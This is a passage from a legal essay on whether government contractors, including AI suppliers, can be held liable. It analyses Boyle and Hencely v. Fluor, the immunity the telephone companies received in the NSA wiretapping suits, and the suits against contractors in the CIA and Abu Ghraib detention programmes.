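Scalia took the idea from the discretionary-function exception. Choosing a helicopter design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and he thought a jury should not revisit that choice in a suit against the manufacturer. The requirements about specifications and conformity ensure that a government officer considered the feature. Scalia added the duty to warn because a supplier with a complete defence might otherwise withhold information about risks for fear of losing the contract.

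The defence has limits. Scalia wrote that if an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatches open. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still obey a state law requiring a safety feature. After Hurricane Katrina, flood victims blamed an engineering firm's work for the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2010) applied the same reasoning and refused the firm the defence because the specifications for that work were not reasonably precise.

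### Combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act also keeps the government immune from claims arising out of the military's combatant activities in wartime. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a suit by Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used this provision to protect contractors. It barred tort claims over a contractor's part in combatant activities if the military had integrated the contractor into them and kept command authority. The contractor did not have to show that anyone had ordered the conduct. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, adopted the same rule.

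The Supreme Court rejected it in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Fluor ran services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the Army required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The Army cleared Ahmad Nayeb to work there although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. In 2016 he blew himself up near a Veterans Day race, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor. Its supervisors were supposed to keep Nayeb in constant view whenever he was away from his work site, but he had walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. He had also built the bomb with tools he checked out but did not need for his job.

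Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed his claims even though, on his account, Fluor had disobeyed the military. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissal was an error. Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do the thing the plaintiff complains about. The Army told Fluor to hire Afghans but did not tell it to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so the contract resembled Scalia's example of an order for an air conditioner. He added that even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only when a suit really challenges the military's own decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* concludes that the ruling also overturns the D.C. Circuit's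 test from *Saleh*.

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives states no part in war, and that a trial would lead a jury to examine the Army's decision to clear Nayeb. Fluor has said it will blame the military, which cannot be a defendant. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly at fault.

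Alito's worry suggests that suits against suppliers could expose what governments do. A contractor facing liability for all the damages has a strong reason to demand documents and question officers about the government's share of the blame, and it may know better than the victim what to ask for. But the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and Alito noted that the government had not ruled that out.

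### Does a general-purpose model have government specifications?

An agency that buys an off-the-shelf AI model is much like the officer who orders helicopters by model number. The agency has chosen a product, but no official has considered how the developer trained the model or how it handles ambiguous requests. *Boyle* is therefore unlikely to protect the developer against a claim about the model's basic design.

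Customised systems are harder to classify. In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, lawyers at Baker Donelson, argue that AI makes each part of the *Boyle* test harder to satisfy. They point out that AI specifications usually describe what a system should achieve, not how to build it. Whether a system conforms to its specifications is a matter of probability, and the supplier generally understands how it fails better than the customer does.

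Suppose ICE orders an address tool like ELITE and requires 90% of its addresses to be current. Officers then raid the wrong house because the software merged the records of two people with the same name. ICE specified a result, and the supplier chose how to match the records, so this looks like the air conditioner example. The supplier would have a much better case if ICE had approved the matching rule after the supplier warned it about shared names. Meeting the 90% requirement would not settle whether the tool conformed to the specifications, because the tool could meet it and still be wrong about this house. And if the supplier retrained the software every month, the version that caused the raid might be one no official had approved.

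*Boyle* would also have to cover sales to an agency like ICE. Scalia wrote about military equipment, but *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* notes that courts have since extended *Boyle* beyond it. Unless federal procurement was involved, a company that sells to a city police force could not rely on the federal interests behind *Boyle* and would have to look to state law.

The duty to warn in *Boyle* gives a supplier some reason to share its test results. A memo about a dangerous flaw helps the plaintiff show knowledge in an accomplice claim, but it helps the supplier's *Boyle* defense if the government received it before the injury. The duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, however, so a company that never tests its system has nothing to disclose. A court could correct this by treating ignorance of an obvious flaw as knowledge, though the wording of Scalia's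 opinion does not require it.

Government pressure to remove safeguards could strengthen a supplier's defence. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) describes the Pentagon's demand that developers dismantle their guardrails to allow "all lawful" military uses. If an agency orders a developer in writing to disable a named safeguard, and the developer warns of the danger and complies, the missing safeguard begins to look like the hatch in *Boyle*. A general request for fewer restrictions would be too vague to support the defence in this way.

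### Is "any lawful use" an authorisation?

An "any lawful use" clause doesn't show that the government authorised whatever its officers later did with the system, though a supplier might argue that it does. *Yearsley* concerns authority that the government gives a contractor, such as an order to build dikes in a particular place. In such a clause, the supplier gives permission to the government, and nothing in it tells the supplier to do anything. The clause also covers only lawful uses, so an unlawful arrest falls outside it.

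The clause could still help a supplier in another way. Suppose a plaintiff argues that the supplier should have blocked officers from acting on low-confidence addresses. The supplier could reply that its contract forbade it to block any lawful use, so state law required the opposite of what it had promised the government. *Boyle* describes this kind of conflict, and the reply would have some force if relying on such addresses was legal. If it was illegal, the supplier could have blocked it without breaking the contract.

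The dispute would therefore depend on whether the use was lawful, which courts often settle only years later. This is one reason a supplier might want specific prohibitions in its contract. The legal site Verdict summarises an argument by the law professor Michael Dorf that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons may already be unlawful, but that Anthropic still had sound reasons to seek explicit exceptions for them. A named exception also gives a later plaintiff a definite limit to cite, as the Navy's opt-in rule did for Gomez by showing exactly where the advertising agency's authority ended.

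### When the order itself is unlawful

A government instruction does not protect a contractor if the government had no power to give it. Thomas relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which a naval captain seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy. The orders went further than Congress had allowed, and the Supreme Court held the captain personally liable to the owner, although he had acted with "pure intention."

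Suppose ICE told a supplier to build a tool that produced arrest paperwork stating that an officer had assessed the person's escape risk when nobody had. ICE cannot validly authorise this, so the *Yearsley* defence would fail. The *Boyle* defence should fail too, since it borrows from an exception that protects official discretion, and officials have no discretion to ignore a legal requirement. But Scalia did not list legality as a condition, and a supplier would probably argue that meeting his three conditions was enough.

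ELITE would be a harder case. ICE can lawfully buy address software, and the Oregon judge's findings concerned what officers did during arrests. Palantir could say it was validly authorised to build the tool and did nothing more. A plaintiff would have to identify something Palantir did beyond supplying it, such as adjusting the software to speed up arrests it knew were unlawful. *Yearsley* would then be a weak defence, because no contract can validly authorise a company to help officers break the law.

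A military AI model might recommend a target and a commander might approve the strike. A suit claiming that the commander should have chosen differently would challenge the military's own decision, and the supplier would have a strong argument, even after *Hencely*, that state law cannot govern that decision. A suit claiming that the supplier skipped a test its contract required, and so delivered a model that confused ambulances with military trucks, would be much more like the case against Fluor.

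Congress often passed private bills to reimburse officers in Captain Little's position, and Alito, citing the legal historian James Pfander, wrote that it appears to have done so for Little. The government could therefore end up paying when an officer was held liable for carrying out its unlawful order. An indemnity for an AI supplier could work the same way. It would give the supplier less reason to refuse an unlawful request, but it would make the agency pay for having made one.

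### Prices and bidders

Contractors say that liability ends up costing the public. Scalia predicted that prices would rise and that some contractors would decline to build what the government wanted. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) repeats his point about prices on behalf of business. Fisher Phillips' *Bad News Good News Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Contractor Immunity Standards* reports that the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Campbell-Ewald* that immunity "reduces the risk that contractors will shy away from governmental work." Days after *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were about to reconsider their prices.

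Prices will probably rise somewhat, but Thomas answered that higher costs do not by themselves give a contractor immunity. The Court has long let states tax and regulate federal contractors like other companies, and during the Second World War it applied a state's minimum milk price to a dairy supplying an army base. Congress can exempt contractors when it wants to, as it did for those who tested atomic weapons. *Has the law of products liability kept up* (2025), in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, raises the question of who bears the loss when a contractor does not pay, and in Boyle's case it was his family.

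The size of the increase also depends on the risk. For example, a hypothetical supplier with a $100 million contract and a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment would need to add about $500,000, or 0.5%, to cover the expected loss. Insurance and legal fees would add more, and a small AI company might not find insurance at any price. But for a large supplier, a 0.5% increase would do little to discourage it from government work or make an agency reconsider a programme.

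Since *Hencely*, a contractor can avoid much of this liability by following the government's instructions. The extra cost falls mainly on companies that ignore those instructions or handle badly what the government left to their judgment, so suppliers have a reason to be careful, but the government has much less reason to change its policies. Hencely can now try to recover damages for Fluor's failure to watch Nayeb, but he still cannot sue the Army for letting Nayeb, a former Taliban member, onto the base.

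## AT&T and the warrantless wiretapping suits

Customers sued the telephone companies that had helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. More than two years later, Congress gave the companies a defence, whereas GEO Group and Fluor had to rely on defences that judges had developed.

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 1978, normally requires the government to get an order from a secret court before conducting this kind of surveillance inside the United States. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005 and reported that telephone companies had given the NSA access to a large share of their traffic. Bush then acknowledged a "terrorist surveillance program", which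 he said covered only international communications.

Tash Hepting and other AT&T customers sued the company in January 2006, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2006), they alleged that AT&T was helping the NSA to track the communications and records of millions of Americans. They said documents from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, showed how the company had set up a surveillance system for the NSA in a San Francisco building. Customers of Verizon, Sprint, BellSouth and other companies brought similar suits, and a judicial panel sent them all to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco.

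The customers had a good legal reason to sue the companies rather than the government. The main damages provision of the Wiretap Act lets people recover damages from anyone who illegally intercepts their communications, "other than the United States." The Stored Communications Act forbids carriers to give customer records to a government agency without proper authority. Congress had therefore expected carriers to refuse unlawful requests, and to pay damages if they complied. AT&T's lawyer agreed in court that the company could have refused.

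### What the companies stood to lose

Both laws set minimum awards, so customers did not have to prove that the surveillance had cost them anything. The Wiretap Act allows a court to award each victim the greater of $10,000 or $100 per day of violation. The Stored Communications Act entitles a successful plaintiff to at least $1,000.

| Claim | Award per customer | Total for one million customers |
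|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, up to 100 days | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Wiretap Act, one year | $36,500 | $36.5 billion |
| Stored Communications Act | $1,000 | $1 billion |

A judge might have awarded much less. Under the Wiretap Act, a court "may" award these damages, and several appeals courts have read that as permission to award nothing. But even a 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. The Senate Intelligence Committee estimated that the suits together sought hundreds of billions of dollars. At $10,000 each, damages for 20 million customers would total $200 billion.

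Congress had already given carriers two defences. The first protects a carrier from liability under these statutes if it follows a written certification, from the Attorney General or another authorised official, that the law requires no warrant and that the request meets all statutory requirements. AT&T might well have had a certification, and Judge Walker thought it would be extraordinary for such a company to help without one. But the government treated the existence of any certification as a state secret, so AT&T could not produce one.

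The second defence, good faith, protects a company that honestly relied on a court order, a subpoena, a statute or certain emergency requests. The list does not include assurances from the President, so AT&T would have had to argue that some statute authorised the programme, and the court would have had to examine what the company knew and believed.

In July 2006 Walker refused to dismiss the case. He rejected the government's state secrets argument, mainly because officials had already acknowledged a programme that could hardly have worked without a telephone company. *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case* (Aftergood, 2006) called the ruling a rare judicial denial of a state secrets claim.

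AT&T also claimed immunity under older cases, which it said protected carriers whenever officials assured them that a wiretap was legal. Walker found those cases ambiguous. In two of them, a telephone company had played a limited technical part in a wiretap, which he thought very different from an alleged dragnet covering almost every customer. He added that a general immunity would let carriers ignore the written certification that Congress had asked for.

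The judge also refused to grant AT&T qualified immunity at that stage. The Supreme Court had held in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap people it considers domestic threats to national security, and the customers alleged that AT&T had given the NSA domestic calls. AT&T and the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*.

### How section 802 works

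The Senate committee worried that, if the suits went on, companies might stop cooperating even with lawful requests. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. Under section 802, a court must dismiss a suit against anyone for assisting an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that at least one of five grounds applies:

1. A FISA court order directed the assistance.
2. A written certification under existing surveillance law covered it.
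3. A directive under certain parts of FISA required it.
4. The assistance was part of an activity that the President authorised between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007 to detect or prevent a terrorist attack, and the company had a written request indicating that the President had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful.
5. The company did not provide the alleged assistance.

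The fourth ground covers the programme that the Times had revealed. It does not require that the programme was lawful, or that the company had good reason to think so. It also does not specify who had to determine legality. The Senate committee, which had seen the letters sent to the companies, reported that all but one cited the Attorney General's judgment. The other letter covered less than 60 days and cited the President's own counsel, who could not have issued the certification that the older law required.

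Only the Attorney General can trigger this immunity, by filing a certification, and he has no duty to do so. The judge must accept the certification if "substantial evidence" supports it, meaning that a reasonable person could find the evidence adequate. The judge may therefore have to accept a certification even if he or she would have reached a different conclusion. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the evidence in private and cannot reveal which ground applied. Customers can submit documents and argue about the law, but they cannot see classified material.

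Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certifications in September 2008. He publicly confirmed the programme that Bush had acknowledged and denied that a dragnet existed. He also certified that at least one of the five grounds covered the claims, which left open whether every company had helped. He gave Walker the details in secret. The customers answered with hundreds of pages of books, interviews and government reports.

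In June 2009, Walker dismissed the suits in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). He credited the customers with "a valiant effort" to challenge certifications that the statute barred them from reviewing, but he found that Mukasey had met his burden. Section 803 of the same Act also barred state investigations of the companies, which several state officials had begun.

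### Why the constitutional objections failed

The customers appealed, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld section 802 in 33 consolidated actions (*In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*).

The customers argued that the Attorney General was in effect repealing surveillance law case by case, which only Congress can do. The Supreme Court had struck down the line-item veto, which let the President cancel parts of spending laws, for that reason. The Ninth Circuit replied that the certification did not change any law. Congress had created the immunity, and officials often trigger protections for other people, as when they grant a witness immunity in return for testimony.

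Walker had found the objection about delegation more serious. Congress can delegate decisions to officials only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and section 802 contains no instruction about when the Attorney General should certify. Walker called this "a close question." He upheld the law because it was narrow, it concerned national security, and the Senate committee's report showed that Congress wanted to protect these companies. The Ninth Circuit had less difficulty, holding that the five grounds for certification limited the Attorney General sufficiently. Those grounds define what he may certify more clearly than they guide his decision whether to certify.

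The customers also argued that Congress had dictated the result of pending cases. Congress may not tell judges what facts to find, but Walker held that it may change the law that applies to a case, even in order to decide that case. Section 802 changed the law and left judges to decide whether the evidence supported the certification. The Ninth Circuit added that judges routinely review the factual findings of government agencies under the same deferential standard.

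The customers also called Mukasey biased because he had publicly supported immunity for the companies. The court answered that he had only certified facts, and that officials may hold opinions about the laws they administer. The customers objected to the secret evidence as well. The court relied on earlier cases in which judges had allowed the government to use classified evidence to designate terrorist organisations, and added that the customers knew all five possible grounds and could contest each.

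The second answer is weak, because a customer who doesn't know whether AT&T received a letter can do little to dispute that it did. The court had a better answer in the Senate report. If the government had successfully claimed state secrets over the same facts, there would probably have been no judicial review, whereas section 802 at least let a judge see the evidence. But no appeals court checked whether Walker had judged that evidence correctly. ZwillGen's *Telecoms Celebrate New Year with End to TSP lawsuits* (2012) notes that the customers did not pursue their challenge to the certifications on appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

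Finally, the customers objected that the law left them no court in which to bring their constitutional claims. Both courts replied that the customers could still sue the government, which had conducted the surveillance.

### Suing the government instead

The Hepting plaintiffs and another customer had already sued the NSA and other defendants on September 18, 2008, the day before the government asked Walker to dismiss the suits against the companies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, Walker dismissed the case in January 2010 because he thought the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown that the alleged violations affected them personally. The Ninth Circuit revived it on the same day it upheld section 802.

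Judge Jeffrey White, who took over when Walker retired, held in 2013 that sovereign immunity barred the claims for damages under FISA and all the statutory claims for an injunction. He allowed the claims for damages under the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act, because a separate law permits some suits against the United States over wilful violations. The courts that dismissed the suits against the companies were therefore right that the customers still had legal claims against the government.

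The plaintiffs still had to prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. White ordered the government to collect all its evidence on that question, and he examined the classified part himself without letting the plaintiffs' lawyers see it. In 2019 he ruled for the government because the plaintiffs could not prove the interception with evidence that a court could use openly. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2021, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 13, 2022, almost 14 years after it began. No court had ruled in the case on whether the surveillance was legal.

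The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, was in a better position. In 2004, while the Treasury was freezing its assets, the government accidentally gave it a top secret document. The charity and two of its lawyers came to believe the NSA had listened to their calls, and they sued. The courts barred them from using the document, so they relied on public evidence, including the FBI's admission that it had used surveillance in its investigation of the charity. In 2010 Walker ruled for them, and he later awarded each lawyer $20,400 under FISA, or $100 a day for 204 days. He also awarded about $2.5 million in legal fees. He awarded the charity no damages because he found that it was a foreign power or the agent of one, as FISA defines those terms. At $20,400 each, damages for a million customers would have totaled $20.4 billion.

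The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in August 2012. JURIST's *Ninth Circuit dismisses Islamic charity wiretapping suit* (2012) reported that the two lawyers lost their fees and the $40,800 they had won between them. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Obama*, McKeown (2012) explained that FISA allows damages against a "person" who violates it, and that Congress had not clearly included the United States in that term. Congress had consented to suits over the government's misuse of information from surveillance, but not over the collection itself. McKeown conceded that this might seem "anomalous and even unfair."

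According to EFF, this meant the plaintiffs could claim damages for the surveillance only from officials personally. They had sued one official, FBI Director Robert Mueller, but the court dismissed that claim because it contained too little detail. One of their two allegations was that Mueller had threatened to resign over doubts about the programme's legality.

The same three judges had upheld the companies' immunity about seven months earlier, partly because customers could still sue the government. McKeown wrote that the Al-Haramain plaintiffs faced "a moving and shrinking target." Section 802 had shielded the companies, and sovereign immunity then shielded the government in the one case in which plaintiffs had proved unlawful surveillance.

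### Did the fear of liability change what companies did?

The companies paid nothing, so any effect of liability on their conduct must have come from the risk of paying. Qwest, a local telephone company in 14 western and midwestern states, is the best-known example. USA Today reported in May 2006 that it had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, said through his lawyer that he had asked in 2001 whether the government had a warrant, learned that it did not, and concluded that helping would break telecommunications law.

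Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. There is reason to doubt him, because he was defending himself against insider trading charges at the time, and a jury convicted him in 2007. If he was telling the truth, Qwest lost contracts because it refused to help, a penalty that the companies that helped avoided.

According to a March 2009 draft report by the NSA's Inspector General, which Edward Snowden later leaked, officials told companies that taking part was voluntary and understood that some might see it as too great a liability. Three companies agreed within days in October 2001. The draft identifies companies only by letter, but Company E is probably Qwest, because the NSA wanted its call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The draft reports that Company E's chief executive agreed to help in February 2002, but its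 general counsel eventually decided against it. Nacchio instead described a firm refusal, though legal doubts seem to have stopped the company in both accounts.

Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the programme was legal. According to the NSA's general counsel, it never took part, because it was worried about liability.

These examples suggest that liability deters some suppliers, even without a judgment against anyone. But the three companies that agreed at the start carried most of the country's international calls, so the refusals left gaps in the programme without stopping it.

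### From presidential request to court order

After the Times article, one of the companies that gave the NSA telephone records became uneasy about doing so voluntarily. The Justice Department believed the President could lawfully authorise the collection, but the company wanted a court order requiring it to provide the records. The NSA's general counsel told the Inspector General that this request drove the decision to seek an order. In May 2006 the FISA court issued one under section 215, the business records provision of the Patriot Act, and the NSA went on collecting call records in bulk.

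This is the best evidence that a supplier's fear of liability changed what the government did. It isn't conclusive, because the company might have feared bad publicity as much as damages. The other parts of the programme came under the court's supervision for additional reasons. The collection of internet traffic records did so in 2004, after Justice Department lawyers objected to the programme. The interception of calls and emails followed in January 2007, several months after a federal judge in Detroit ruled it unconstitutional in a suit against the NSA. An appeals court later dismissed that suit for lack of standing. In 2008, in the same Act that gave the companies immunity, Congress created section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad with the compelled help of US companies.

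The court orders gave customers some protection. Judges limited how analysts could search the telephone records and how long the NSA could keep them, and in 2009 the court restricted the agency's access after learning that it had broken the rules. But in a January 2014 report, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that section 215 did not authorise the collection. The court had been approving it since 2006, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal until 2013. That year, one of the court's judges noted that no company had ever challenged an order to hand over the records in bulk.

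The order therefore helped the company more than its customers, because the government kept the records and the company no longer had a reason to question whether the collection was lawful. The bulk collection of telephone records ended only after the Guardian published an order in June 2013, leaked by Snowden, that required Verizon to hand them over. Because the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, it could prove that its records had been collected, which the Jewel plaintiffs could not. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the programme was illegal, and Congress replaced it with a system in which the companies kept the records and the NSA requested specific ones. The ACLU's suit was against government officials and won no damages.

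### The protections that remain

Section 702 now protects providers in advance from lawsuits over help they give in accordance with a directive, and the government pays them for it. A provider can challenge a directive before the FISA court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo resisted similar demands under a temporary 2007 law, and the government sought fines of $250,000 a day before Yahoo lost and complied in 2008. In the model of when a supplier would refuse, these rules bring the chance of paying damages close to zero and make refusal expensive.

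Section 702 is temporary and Congress has renewed it several times, while section 802 has no expiry date. Only section 802's fourth ground is limited to 2001 to 2007. The others apply to any period, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed when it upheld Walker's dismissal of four plaintiffs' claims about conduct before September 11. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can receive section 702 directives to include many with access to equipment for carrying or storing communications. A cloud company that hosts conversations with an AI system could be among them. If it handed over those conversations under a directive, its customers could not sue it for doing so.

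By contrast, an AI company that sells the NSA a model for analysing data the agency already has would be working under a contract, not a court order, certification or directive. It could probably use section 802 only if it had not provided the alleged assistance. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the contractor defences or the state secrets privilege.

Presidents have continued to offer companies assurances that no statute provides for. In 2024 Congress passed a law that effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. App stores that kept offering the app faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed it when the law took effect in January 2025. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, but the two companies did not restore TikTok until February,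 after the department gave them written assurances.

In letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others during 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies that they had broken no law and would face no liability. She also gave up any claims the government might have against them for the period the letters covered. A public promise from the President had not been enough for Apple and Google, which shows how much a large potential penalty can matter. The letters also show how easily the executive can remove that pressure when it wants a supplier's help.

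The TikTok letters may still be safer for the companies than those telephone companies received after 2001. Only the government can enforce the TikTok law, so Bondi was giving up the government's own claims, although a future administration might dispute her power to do so. The wiretapping claims belonged to the customers, and the executive could not waive them by letter. An AI supplier with a similar letter about surveillance or detention would face the same problem if the victims had claims of their own, and it would need a valid defence in court or another law like section 802.

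## Contractors in the post-9/11 detention programmes

Congress gave the telephone companies immunity from their customers' suits. Contractors that worked on the government's detention programmes in the same years got no comparable immunity, and former detainees who said they had been tortured sued several of them. One suit ended before the company had answered the complaint. Another settled less than three weeks before trial. A third led to a $42 million verdict, which an appeals court threw out in August 2026.

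The CIA and the military had held these detainees abroad, which made the government even harder to sue than it is for someone arrested in the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and the Alien Tort Statute does not waive the government's immunity. In WSWS's *CIA contractors settle ACLU torture lawsuit* (2017), Paul Hoffman, one of the lawyers who sued two psychologists working for the CIA, explained the choice of defendants by saying they were "private citizens not entitled to government sovereign immunity."

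### Mohamed v. Jeppesen: why secrecy ended the case

After September 11 the CIA secretly flew terrorism suspects to other countries for detention and interrogation, a practice known as extraordinary rendition. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, an American company, alleging that it had planned the flights and arranged support for the aircraft and crews. No court ever tested their allegations, which the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc* (2010). Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian living legally in Britain, said that Moroccan agents held him for 18 months, broke his bones and cut him all over his body with a scalpel. He said the CIA then kept him in near-total darkness in Afghanistan, where he lost 40 to 60 pounds in four months. He later spent almost five years at Guantánamo Bay.

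The men had some evidence that Jeppesen knew what the flights were for, in the form of a declaration from a former employee. They also alleged that the company had falsified flight plans to hide CIA flights from European air traffic controllers. If they had proved the falsification, it would have been the kind of unusual help that the Supreme Court later distinguished from routine service in *Taamneh*.

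The government joined the case before Jeppesen had answered the complaint and asked the judge to dismiss it, invoking the state secrets privilege. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides independently whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the judge excludes the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private company cannot claim or waive it.

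A suit can sometimes continue without the secret evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three civilians had died when a military aircraft carrying secret electronics crashed. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report, but allowed the families to try to prove negligence without it. A court dismisses a case under *Reynolds* only if the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secrets, if the defendant would lose a valid defence without them, or if secret and public facts are so entangled that any trial would risk exposing the secrets. A harsher rule, from an 1876 case about a Civil War spy's pay, bars a suit outright if its subject is itself secret.

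The trial judge dismissed the suit under the harsher rule, and three appeals judges revived it in 2009. In September 2010 a panel of eleven judges voted 6–5 to dismiss it again. Judge Fisher, writing for the majority, accepted that the rendition programme was no longer secret, because officials including the President had acknowledged it. He also assumed the men might be able to prove their whole case from public documents. But he found "precious little Jeppesen could say" in its defence without revealing how the government does or does not conduct covert operations. If the company denied planning a particular flight, for example, it would disclose something about whom the CIA used. Fisher thought no protective order could contain that risk.

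The dissenters wanted the government to object to specific evidence as the men tried to use it. That seems the better approach, since nobody yet knew which facts Jeppesen would dispute. Fisher replied that the majority had studied the classified material closely enough to conclude that a trial was impossible, but outsiders cannot check this. He conceded that officials accused of serious wrongdoing might invoke the state secrets privilege to protect themselves. Judge Walker had rejected a similar argument for dismissal in *Hepting*, but under Fisher's reasoning AT&T might have avoided liability even without section 802.

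The court ordered the government to pay all parties' costs on the appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Wilusz 2011, *Federal Civil Procedure*). The men recovered nothing from Jeppesen, and the company never had to say whether it had arranged the flights.

An AI company working on a classified network could end up in the same position as these contractors. Logs of the people its model had flagged for detention would probably be secret, and only the agency could decide whether to claim the state secrets privilege over them. The claim might save the company from a judgment it deserved, or prevent an innocent company from showing that officers had never used its model.

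### Salim v. Mitchell: a settlement with the CIA behind it

James Mitchell and John "Bruce" Jessen were psychologists who had helped train American soldiers to withstand capture. The training exposed soldiers to isolation, insults and waterboarding, and NPR (2017) reported that the two men were the first to propose using these tactics on detainees. The government paid them $81 million before ending their contract in 2009, according to Prison Legal News.

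In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued them in federal court in Washington State on behalf of two former prisoners, Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ahmed Ben Soud, and the relatives of a third, Gul Rahman, who had died of cold in the CIA's custody. The suit drew on a summary, made public in December 2014, of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the programme. The Justice Department intervened to protect classified information but did not try to stop the case, according to Talking Points Memo's *Legal Deal Over Harsh CIA Interrogations Marks Accountability Milestone*. The case got as far as it did partly for that reason, since *Jeppesen* would have given the department a strong argument for stopping it.

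Judge Justin Quackenbush rejected three attempts by the psychologists to end the suit. In 2016 they argued that it raised political questions unfit for a court, and that they shared the government's immunity. In January 2017 they argued that the court had lost jurisdiction under the Military Commissions Act, which restricts suits by foreigners whom the United States has detained as enemy combatants. Finally, they asked for judgment without a trial, as did the ACLU for its clients. The judge refused both requests in August, according to the ACLU of Washington (2017) and Legal Reader. The case was then due to go before a jury on September 5.

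The parties settled on August 17. The ACLU's *CIA Torture Psychologists Settle Lawsuit* (2017) called the settlement a first for a case involving CIA torture. In a joint statement, reproduced in JURIST's *Settlement reached in lawsuit over CIA interrogation techniques* (2017), Mitchell and Jessen acknowledged working with the CIA on a programme that "contemplated the use of specific coercive methods". The statement also attributed Rahman's death to abuse in the programme. Mitchell said separately that others had abused the plaintiffs without the psychologists' knowledge or consent.

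The settlement amount is confidential, and it is not clear who paid it. The Senate committee reported that the CIA had given the psychologists' company a multi-year indemnity in 2007 and had since paid more than $1 million under it. Taxpayers therefore probably covered some or all of the settlement. In the model of when a supplier would refuse, a full indemnity removes the threat of damages.

Rahman died in November 2002, so an indemnity promised in 2007 cannot explain why the psychologists took the work. It could have reassured them as they continued, and it gave later contractors some reason to expect the same treatment. An indemnity also helps victims by putting a solvent payer behind a defendant who might not be able to pay.

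The settlement spared the psychologists a verdict and left no appeals court ruling for later detainees to cite. Dror Ladin, an ACLU lawyer, called the outcome "a clear warning for anyone who thinks they can torture with impunity." But other contractors cannot tell how much the psychologists' conduct cost, so one with its own indemnity would have little reason to heed the warning.

The detainees received money, and their lawyers also questioned the psychologists and several CIA officials on video. The government declassified some documents. Ladin told The Intercept (2017) that every earlier case about the CIA's torture programme had ended at the outset. Ben Soud said he felt justice had been done.

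### Al Shimari v. CACI: liability without laying a hand on anyone

In 2003 the Army ran short of interrogators at Abu Ghraib, the prison outside Baghdad where it held thousands of Iraqis, so the government hired CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company, to supply some. In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc* (2026), the Fourth Circuit recounts that CACI worried that many of the people it sent were not properly qualified. Military officers were supposed to supervise the CACI interrogators but did so poorly, and some interrogators began giving instructions to the military police who guarded the detainees.

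Between October and December 2003, guards abused Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal; Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit vendor; and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. The abuse included sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and threats against their families. Reports of abuse reached CACI's headquarters that October, but the company did not intervene. The men sued in 2008.

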